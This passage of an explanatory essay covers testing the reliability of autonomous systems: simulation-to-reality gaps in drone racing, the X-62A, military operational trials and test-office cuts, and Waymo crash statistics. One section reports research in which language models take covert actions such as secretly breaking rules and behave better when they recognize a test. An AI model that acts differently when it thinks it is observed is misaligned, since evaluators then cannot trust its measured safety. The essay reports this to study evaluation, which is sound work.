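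Many of the comparisons are also small. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator with reality on one task, putting a carrot on a plate, using three programs. Two succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both. The paper explains that a larger check would require rebuilding many recorded scenes exactly, including textures and camera positions, although the simulator was meant to avoid real trials.

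*H2RBench* (2026) compares four methods on each task. Rankings of four are unstable, and a random ordering is right one time in 24, so the paper combines all 16 pairs of method and task. This helps, but it also means a simulator can get a high correlation just by showing which tasks are hard, as Badithela and colleagues' simulator did with the robot arm's hardest starting position.

A high correlation is also little evidence about rare failures. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the success rates of eight trackers, which range from 20 to 90 percent of flights. It could still miss a fault that makes the drone hit a power line once in 1,000 flights, because that fault would hardly change any of the success rates.

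### Fifty seconds of real flight

Drone racing has produced some of the clearest experiments with aircraft. The drones must fly through square gates in a fixed order, so failure is easy to define, and their performance can be compared with that of human champions.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone the team built at the University of Zurich and Intel. One neural network finds the gates in the camera image, and another flies the drone. Training the second network by trial and error in a simulator took 50 minutes on one workstation.

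A network trained only in simulation flies poorly on a real drone unless someone corrects for the differences between the simulator and reality. Kaufmann's group therefore flew the drone around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They compared these recordings with the drone's own estimate of its position to build a model of its sensor errors. They also measured how its movements differed from the simulated ones. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the network further in it, with a fifth as much practice as in the original training. Repeating the cycle with more real flights made almost no further difference.

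The corrected Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time by half a second. This is strong evidence that a small amount of well-measured real data can make a simulator good enough for a hard task. Without these corrections, the drone would probably have done far worse. In separate simulated tests, the group gave three competing methods either noisy sensors or more realistic aerodynamics, and none could finish a lap. When the group gave them the same model of sensor errors, all three improved, but only Swift finished reliably.

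Swift relied on more real data than those 50 seconds, however. The researchers had already used motion-capture recordings of real flights on the same track to work out the aerodynamic forces in the simulator, and detailed flight logs to model the battery and motors. The network that finds the gates was a separate component that was not trained on the 50 seconds of data. Measurements this accurate are also rarely available in combat.

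Winning races is also a different task from flying reliably. Swift lost 10 of its 25 races: 4 because it hit a gate, 4 because it hit the opponent and 2 because it was slower. It would therefore have failed at least 8 of the 25 flights if the task had been to finish without a collision. Swift took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, while the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead.

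Kaufmann and colleagues also warned that Swift could fail if the lighting changed, because it relied on the track looking as it had during training. The human pilots coped with such changes. They could also often carry on after a crash if the drone still flew, which Swift had not been trained to do.

### What broke in Abu Dhabi

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed some of Swift's advantages. The organizers supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera, and did not allow motion capture. Teams could not measure the track precisely. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. It flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reached about 100 kilometers an hour, and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

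The Delft group trained its network on many different simulated drones instead of correcting the simulator until it matched one real drone. It varied properties such as thrust and drag at random, often by 40 or 50 percent, so that the network would learn to fly the real drone whatever its exact properties were. In Kaufmann's simulated tests, a method of this kind had failed to finish a lap under changed conditions. The Delft group's success in Abu Dhabi suggests that varied training can replace some of the precise measurement, although the group still relied on real flights to set up the drone and adjust its camera.

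The experiment also directly compared simulated and real reliability. The group trained six versions of the network and ran each through 100 simulated flights with randomly varied physics. About 90 percent of the flights succeeded. The average simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates were a poorer guide to real crashes. According to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, co-author Guido de Croon said that the network was trained in a physics simulator without simulated vision. The simulator therefore did not accurately reproduce the errors in position that bad images caused, and those errors led to some of the real crashes.

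One version, M23, succeeded on 38 of 43 real flights, or 88 percent, which is close to its success rate in simulation. But most of its real mishaps came from hardware trouble or software still under development, while the simulated drones failed because of variations in their physics. A simulator can match the real failure rate without reproducing the real causes of failure, and the match may then disappear once the hardware is fixed.

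M17, the version that won the time trial, crashed on 2 of 7 flights. Both crashes happened because sharp turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in speed, past its limit of 16 times the force of gravity. Its readings became very inaccurate, and the drone could no longer estimate its position correctly. Bahnam and colleagues changed the software to ignore the sensor and use a physical model of the drone whenever the two differed too much. Two of the four flights without this change ended in crashes, and all three flights with it succeeded. Three successful flights are weak evidence, since the failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent. Running the new software on the logs of the failed flights provided better evidence, because it correctly worked out the path that had taken the drone into a gate.

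Under hard acceleration, the drone's camera cable bent and touched other electronics, which corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images on ten recorded flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes, but on another the drone finished both laps with half of its images corrupted. Engineers could simulate this fault once they knew about it, but few would think of it beforehand. Finding it therefore required real flights, though flights in an exhibition hall were enough.

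Other teams' results varied widely between events. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a system that came third in the time trial. Its developers used practice sessions before the finals to collect images of the gates and adjust their software. Their drone passed all 22 gates in a race against other autonomous drones, but only 8 of 22 in the contest against humans. The Delft drone, by contrast, won against humans but flew into a slower drone in the multi-drone race because it could not detect or avoid other drones. In *On Your Own* (2025), a separate study that used no sensors on the track, the best human lap took 5.04 seconds and the best autonomous lap took 5.60, and the human won head-to-head.

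The drones were faster when the competition returned in January 2026, but changed conditions still caused failures. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organizers, reports that a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi set the fastest autonomous lap. But the human champion MinChan Kim beat the institute's drone in a best-of-nine final. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was 4–4 when the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover.

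A researcher from the institute told the newspaper that lighting conditions missing from a drone's training could disrupt its camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb its sensors until it lost control. Kaufmann's group had warned about lighting and recovery in 2023, so these problems had persisted through more than two years of rapid progress. In a race between four autonomous drones on the same day, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiraled off course and only one finished.

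Racing is an easy test in some ways, because the gates are fixed, look alike and are not concealed, and the drone carries a map of them. A tracker that has to follow a camouflaged truck would probably need much more real data than Swift did. But the racing experiments do show that the amount of data is a poor measure of its value, since a minute of flight with accurate measurements was enough to correct Swift's simulator and thousands of hours of video without them might not have been.

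### From a simulated dogfight to a real F-16

Software has also moved from simulation to flight in a much larger aircraft. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight companies to a tournament of simulated dogfights. In 2020 the winning program beat an expert human pilot, also in simulation. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that software from the same research effort first flew a real aircraft in December 2022. The aircraft was the X-62A, an F-16 modified for such tests.

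It made 21 test flights by September 2023, some of them against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the team began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to head-on passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

These flights are good evidence that programs trained largely in simulation can control a full-size fighter. They don't help much in measuring the gap between simulation and reality, because the public record has no real-world score to compare with a simulated one. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to say how often the X-62A won. Ryan Hefron, the DARPA program manager, said the purpose was to show that his team could test such software safely, which would not have required winning.

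Even with the results, it would be hard to calculate a reliability figure from the flights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight, so the flights tested many versions, each only briefly. Changing the software this often makes sense during development. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the software after training it in simulation, to check how live flight differs from the simulator. The team can change the software in response to flight data and fly it again within hours. As with Swift, this useful cycle of deploying and improving took place without an enemy.

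### Replacing photographs with synthetic images

A tracker also has to recognize trucks in pictures, so correcting a simulator's physics solves only part of the problem. The Delft drone's gate detector was trained on synthetic and real images in a ratio of 3,500 to 500. The developers made the synthetic images by pasting distorted pictures of gates onto backgrounds such as warehouses and parking lots, then adding blur and noise. This mixture worked well enough for the drone to win a race, but measuring how many real photographs the synthetic ones replaced requires training detectors on different mixtures and testing them all on the same real images.

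In *Playing for Data* (2016), Richter, Vineet and colleagues took about 25,000 images of street scenes from a computer game and labeled each pixel as road, car, building and so on. A network trained on these images and a third of a set of real street photographs did better than one trained on the full set of photographs alone.

There is no good reason to expect exactly the same ratio for trucks under nets, seen from the air, but if it held, the developer of the hypothetical drone unit could train on 200 memory cards plus synthetic images and do at least as well as with all 600. The street dataset was also small, with a few hundred training photographs, so the 25,000 game images replaced a fairly modest number of real ones. The third of the real photographs that remained in training came from the same source as the test photographs, so the network had seen real examples of the test conditions.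 The experiment supports using synthetic images to supplement a small collection of real ones, but it does not show that a developer could do without real images.

Real photographs do not guarantee good results in a new setting either. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these than on the original test photographs, although the researchers had not deliberately changed the place, season or camera.

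Classifiers have improved a great deal since 2019, so the drop in accuracy may be different today. But if a tracker's success rate fell by that much, say from 95 to 83 percent, it would lose the truck more than three times as often. A move from summer fields to snow, or from a daylight camera to an infrared one, changes the images far more than collecting a second set of images did.

### Systems that can recognize a test

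All of these comparisons assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Unlike a racing drone, some language models can recognize that they are probably in a test, and this can change what they do.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied a method of training AI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a wide range of tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered this awareness, models took fewer covert actions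 if they believed they were being tested than if they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests.

Suppose a model takes covert actions 10 percent of the time in real use, but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80 percent of tests. The testers will measure a rate of 2 percent. Running more tests won't correct this, and neither will weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in use, unless the testers can tell which tests the model recognized. If they can, they should measure the rate only on the tests it didn't recognize, where it would be 10 percent.

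One response is to build the tests from real use. OpenAI has since taken past conversations with its models, removed information that identified the users, and had a newer model rewrite the original reply. The model then has far fewer clues that it is being tested, because a real person wrote the messages. As with any log replay, though, nobody knows how the recorded user would have responded to the new model. If the model also uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, the testers have to simulate what those tools would have returned, and a mistake in the simulation could reveal the test.

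Researchers have demonstrated this problem in language models, but there is no comparable evidence for drone software. A small network that only outputs a truck's position in a picture is very unlikely to detect that it is on a test range. It may still perform better there because the trucks are clean, but that is ordinary distribution shift, which testers can measure by covering the trucks in mud.

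## Independent trials on test ranges

A buyer would have reason to doubt the hypothetical tracker's score even if its maker hired a test range, covered the trucks in mud and flew there for a month, because the company would have chosen the flights, supplied the pilots and decided what counted as a failure. An operational test takes those decisions away from the developer.

### What the developer no longer decides

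Before the first flight, the testers write a plan that fixes the number of flights, the conditions and the definition of failure. Suppose the tracker loses the truck in 6 of 40 flights, or 15 percent. A developer could then blame three of the losses on pilots who pressed the wrong button, leave those flights out, and report 3 losses in 37, or 8 percent. The explanation may well be true, but if ordinary soldiers press the wrong button that often, the unit will lose those trucks too. Testers can still discard a flight for a good reason, such as a breakdown of the range's jammer, as long as the plan listed that reason.

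Typical users matter for the same reason. A company pilot knows which maneuvers disrupt the tracker and may avoid them without thinking, but a soldier with two weeks of training will not avoid them.

Whoever judges a trial should also have nothing to gain from the result. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, oversees such trials for major US weapons. FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports* describes two examples from the office's annual report on 2025. The Navy's new jamming pod did as well as the old one, and sometimes better, against the threats on open-air ranges. DOT&E still judged it unsuitable for missions, mainly because it was unreliable. A new infrared sensor for the F/A-18 fighter detected realistic targets at useful ranges, but the operational test exposed problems that limited its value in air combat. Neither system is autonomous, but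 in both cases a seller could truthfully have quoted the favorable findings and left out the rest.

### Eighty planned flights

Combat units fly where they are needed, so their records contain many flights in some conditions and none in others. Suppose most of the 600 recorded flights from the earlier example took place by day, over uncovered trucks, with only the radio link jammed. Testers can instead spread their flights evenly across conditions. In a hypothetical trial, they vary the light, the jamming and whether the truck is covered. With two options for each, there are eight combinations, and the testers fly each one ten times.

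| Light | What the enemy jams | Truck | Flights in the combat record | Trucks lost in 10 trial flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Radio link | Bare | 410 | 0 |
| Day | Radio link | Netted | 90 | 1 |
| Day | Link and satellite navigation | Bare | 70 | 1 |
| Day | Link and satellite navigation | Netted | 12 | 2 |
| Dusk | Radio link | Bare | 15 | 1 |
| Dusk | Radio link | Netted | 3 | 2 |
| Dusk | Link and satellite navigation | Bare | 0 | 2 |
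| Dusk | Link and satellite navigation | Netted | 0 | 7 |

The tracker handles any one difficulty and handles two fairly well, but it loses 7 in 10 trucks when all three occur together. The combat record includes no flights in those conditions.

Statisticians call this a factorial design, and it gives more information per flight than changing one condition at a time. All 80 flights help to measure the effects of light, nets and jamming. For light, the tracker lost the truck on 12 of 40 flights at dusk and 4 of 40 by day. If the testers had started from the easiest combination and changed one condition at a time, they would have flown only four combinations, 20 times each. They would probably have seen losses of around 10 percent for each change and might have guessed 30 percent for all three together. Even with only ten flights in the bottom row, the true rate there is unlikely to be below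 35 percent.

Testers also shuffle the order of the flights as far as daylight allows. If all the flights over netted trucks took place on one windy day, the testers could not tell the effect of the nets from the effect of the wind.

The trial's overall loss rate of 20 percent (16 in 80) does not predict any unit's losses, because no unit meets the eight combinations equally often. Weighting the same results by how often each combination appears in the combat record gives a loss rate of 3.4 percent. This estimate is uncertain because more than two-thirds of the weight falls on the top row, where ten flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate as high as 26 percent. Testers who mainly wanted to predict this unit's results would fly the top row's combination far more often.

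Testing quickly becomes more expensive as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two options each make 1,024 combinations, so testers fly only a carefully chosen fraction of them. As a result, they sometimes cannot tell whether one condition or a combination of two others caused the failures.

### The American rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012, with its last known revision in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. It does not cover unarmed platforms, such as drones that only film.

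The 2023 text requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get input from the operator. The system must be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, but the policy sets no numerical threshold, so officials have to decide whether, for example, 95 percent reliability is good enough.

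Senior officials must also review and approve certain weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and a law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

Changes to a weapon, including those that result from machine learning, require new testing to confirm that the weapon has kept its safety features and still operates as intended. A developer that retrains its model every week therefore has to do some testing every week.

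The 2023 version of the directive may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year to keep pace with AI. The deadline was September 3, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording needs to check whether a newer version has replaced it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that a separate Pentagon order on AI suppliers implied that officials would reassess earlier restraints. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, even if it runs far from any drone, which would bring more software under the testing rules.

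DOT&E's guidance on AI, a 2024 manual, calls for keeping an independent test set hidden from developers. It explains how to evaluate a learned component, whereas the directive sets requirements for the whole weapon. The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the racing drone Swift, so testers of a similar military drone would have to work out part of their approach themselves.

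### The 2025 cut to the test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The office reports directly to the secretary of defense and to Congress, which gives it some protection from the managers whose weapons it evaluates.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of about half to the staff of the Pentagon's testing office. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 people at the time and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Critics usually cite a larger cut, from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, but that figure is larger partly because many of those positions were empty. By September 2025 the number of civilian positions had recovered to 45, according to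 Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Hegseth argued in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year. In November he made the broader case: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

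A drone that works 80 percent of the time this year may save more soldiers than one that works 95 percent of the time in three years. The armed services also have their own test organizations, such as the Air Force's AFOTEC, so testing continues even with a smaller DOT&E. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

But the same audit found that the cut had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The staff who assess individual programs told the auditors they had to take on more programs, some in fields they did not know. Military Times reported that one of the gaps was in electronic warfare. Trials under jamming need that expertise most. The office also abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives and emerging technologies, and the staff lost access to test data for about two months because a support contract was interrupted.

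The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, with some leaving the list for ordinary reasons such as completed testing or cancellation. Even so, the workload grew from about two programs per authorized civilian position to nearly four. The office has 45 of these positions, and some are administrative. It oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a faster acquisition route called the middle tier, and its staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid operational tests. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programs.

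GAO identified a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a confirmed case. That counts somewhat in the Pentagon's favor, but an office with fewer testers is also less likely to document such a case.

Lawmakers object to how the cut was made as well as to the cut itself. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), they complained that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify it, and pointed to a new law that requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) argues that the military should adopt AI faster, but warns that gutting its testing capacity could discourage adoption, since soldiers will use autonomous systems only as far as they trust them.

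Project Agincourt may also change who judges autonomous systems. Hegseth started it on September 30, 2026, to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside soldiers would quickly learn how they really fly the drones. But the testers would also work for an organization that wants to deploy those drones, which is a reason to keep an outside evaluator.

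### Demonstrations, exercises and tests

A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, while a test estimates how often it succeeds. The X-62A's dogfights were demonstrations in this sense because officials withheld the score.

Large exercises can provide conditions that staged flights usually lack, such as ordinary crews, crowded radio channels and some confusion. They can show, for example, whether a fighter pilot has time to answer a drone's request for instructions. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reported in September that the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are drones designed to work with crewed fighters, would join an exercise called Emerald Flag, giving the service a new way to try them out with crewed aircraft.

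The organizers of an exercise also want to train people, so they may restart an event that went wrong or change the plan halfway through. To get a failure rate from Emerald Flag, the Air Force would need to define the drones' tasks and what counts as a failure in advance, then record every task and every time a person took over. If the drones completed 27 of 30 tasks, their true failure rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. If the pilots had learned to give the drones only easy tasks, that range would be too low for hard ones.

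The announcement that the drones would take part is therefore evidence of the program's progress, but not of the drones' reliability. A later announcement that the exercise had gone well would not be evidence of their reliability either.

### What a range leaves out

Official trials are often very small. In fiscal 2025 the Navy tested a new missile for attacking air-defense radars three times against simulated defenses, and only one test succeeded, FlightGlobal reported. In one of the other two, range safety ended the missile's flight after release. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate from 1 to 91 percent. The tests were useful because engineers can investigate each failure, but they provide very little evidence of how often the missile will work. The missile also flies too far for most test sites, so the Navy has to coordinate several ranges for one trial. Small drones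 are cheaper and need less space, which makes a trial with 80 or 300 flights much more practical.

Jamming is harder to arrange because a powerful jammer can disrupt aircraft and radios well beyond the range. Testers need clearance and may have to limit the jammer's power, hours or frequencies. Slow clearance is a known obstacle, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order to speed up spectrum approvals for systems that defend against drones. With these limits, a tracker may do well on the range partly because the jamming there is weaker than in a war.

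The enemy on a range also tends to follow a script. This is partly deliberate, since the testers in the 80-flight trial could not compare dusk with day if the jammer's crew changed tactics in between. But a scripted crew is not the adaptive adversary that the directive calls for. One solution is to run two trials. In the first, the enemy follows the script, and the testers estimate failure rates. In the second, a separate team gets a budget, a few weeks and permission to defeat the tracker however it can. The second trial gives no failure rate for ordinary use, but it may reveal a simple trick that defeats the tracker every time. Steckler recommends more investment in this kind of testing, called red-teaming. It partly answers the argument for combat data, though a red team may not know what a real enemy knows.

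Buyers and the public may never see the results. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports. It said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). That danger is plausible for future reports, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw old ones, because foreign governments have had years to copy them and the watchdog group POGO has put them in a public archive. The restriction also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims against the official findings.

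### A new version every week

Even a good trial can produce results that are out of date. If a developer updates its software every week, the results of a four-month trial will apply to a version about 17 updates old. Fast updates are a large part of what combat-software companies sell, and freezing the software during the trial would give the enemy time to adapt to it.

The usual reply is that testing can be continuous. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start, test in repeated small rounds, collect feedback from users throughout, and use digital twins, computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system. The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and part of five more. It rejected one addressed to the Navy about agreements with users on continuing feedback. In their August letter, the lawmakers wrote that the Pentagon had not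 yet carried out any of the 13.

Continuous testing of the tracker might mean running each new version overnight on recorded and simulated flights, then flying it 12 times in difficult conditions before release. Suppose a version goes back to the developer if it has two or more losses in those 12 flights. This rule would reject 91 percent of updates that raised the loss rate from 5 to 30 percent, but also about one in eight updates that left it at 5 percent. It would pass about two in three updates that doubled the loss rate to 10 percent. Detecting a doubling reliably takes more than 150 flights, which few units could fly every week.

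Weekly checks can therefore stop a disastrous update, but small losses of reliability could build up unnoticed over several versions. A full trial every few months would catch such a decline, even though its exact result would soon be out of date. Testers could also save effort by reusing old results when an update changes little. The September order on counter-drone systems applies this idea to safety reviews by barring the services from repeating one for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. But it is hard to tell which changes to a neural network are material without testing them.

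To replace the slow trial, continuous testing also requires someone to keep monitoring the system after it enters service. When GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

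## What the driverless-car record shows

Outsiders can follow driverless taxis more closely than any other autonomous systems once they are in service. In the United States their operators must report crashes to the government, and the largest operator, Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

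| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that the human rate is exact and that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. The bottom row has the widest interval because it is based on only three crashes.

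*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a paper from October 2026, summarizes earlier versions of this comparison that Waymo's researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal. Over 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer that would appear in police records. Over 56.7 million miles, they split the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

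### From crash reports to a rate

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers requires deciding what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact, while human drivers' crashes mostly enter the statistics when police file a report. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, in 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reports, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would therefore make its cars look far worse than they are.

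In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded 241, mostly because a person was driving, the car was not on a public road or the event did not amount to a crash. For each of the other 736, they read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

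Next comes the exposure. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, according to the company.

The human benchmark has to cover similar driving. The IIHS researchers used police records and government mileage estimates for the same urban areas, and left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. They counted 900,509 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. An involvement is one vehicle in one crash, and a fleet likewise counts each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022, police across the United States reported 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

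The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Teoh and colleagues don't adjust the human rate. Instead, they use a reasonable-person test to remove the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

With these choices made, the arithmetic is short:

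Waymo: 64 / 50 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 900,509 / 222,000 = 4.06 per million miles

Rate ratio: 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.315

Waymo's cars therefore crashed 68 percent less often. To calculate the interval, we start with the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm, which is roughly √(1/64 + 1/900,509), or 0.125. Raising e to the power of 1.96 × 0.125 gives 1.28 (which matches Waymo's crash rate by coincidence). Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.28 gives a range of 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the published interval. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, 64, so data from another 100 billion miles of human driving would hardly narrow the range.

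Pooling the cities makes little difference to the result, even though Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco and human driving was more spread out. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there, as in the jamming example, gives a reduction of 67 percent instead of 68.

### Which outcomes the record can settle

The record on injuries and airbag deployments where Waymo operates is now strong enough to separate types of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have been in about 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and other drivers probably cause most of them. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent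 less often, and the interval for the second figure just includes no difference.

The record is much weaker where samples are small. In Austin, the IIHS study found a crash rate slightly above the human rate, based on two crashes. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87 percent below the human rate to nearly four times it.

Fatal crashes take the longest to compare because they are so rare. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 of them, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two, chance could still plausibly explain the difference. Even a fleet that was truly 80 percent safer would have about a one-in-three chance of being in two or more. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. It has driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and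 Paddock calculated for RAND, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies.

Combining deaths with serious injuries partly solves this problem, but three crashes are still very few. Waymo takes each crash's severity from the police report and classes it as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. If two of the unknown cases later turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 91 percent.

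### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, but its crash counts come from reports it must file with the government, and it publishes the data behind its calculations, so others can repeat them. The IIHS study is independent and used a different method, but it relied on Waymo for the mileage, the one number outsiders cannot easily check. A modest error in the mileage would not change the conclusion. Even if the true mileage for those years were half of what Waymo reported, its crash rate would still be 37 percent below the human rate.

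The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little between its five areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while its human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between the cities' reductions comes from the benchmark. After the correction for unreported crashes, the IIHS rate matches Waymo's benchmark almost exactly in Phoenix but is only about 1.9 in San Francisco. One likely reason is that IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the parts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's choice is more sensible for its own cars, but with the IIHS rate its reduction in San Francisco would be roughly 64 percent instead of 90.

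Others object that average human driving is a poor standard because it includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar far too low. Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe." Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. But to match Waymo's rate, they would have to have injury crashes 82 percent less often than the average driver.

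Some narrower benchmarks exist. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Claims are a useful check because they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) covered far fewer miles and used human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark. It found that driverless cars from Cruise, a Waymo rival, had a higher crash rate than Waymo's.

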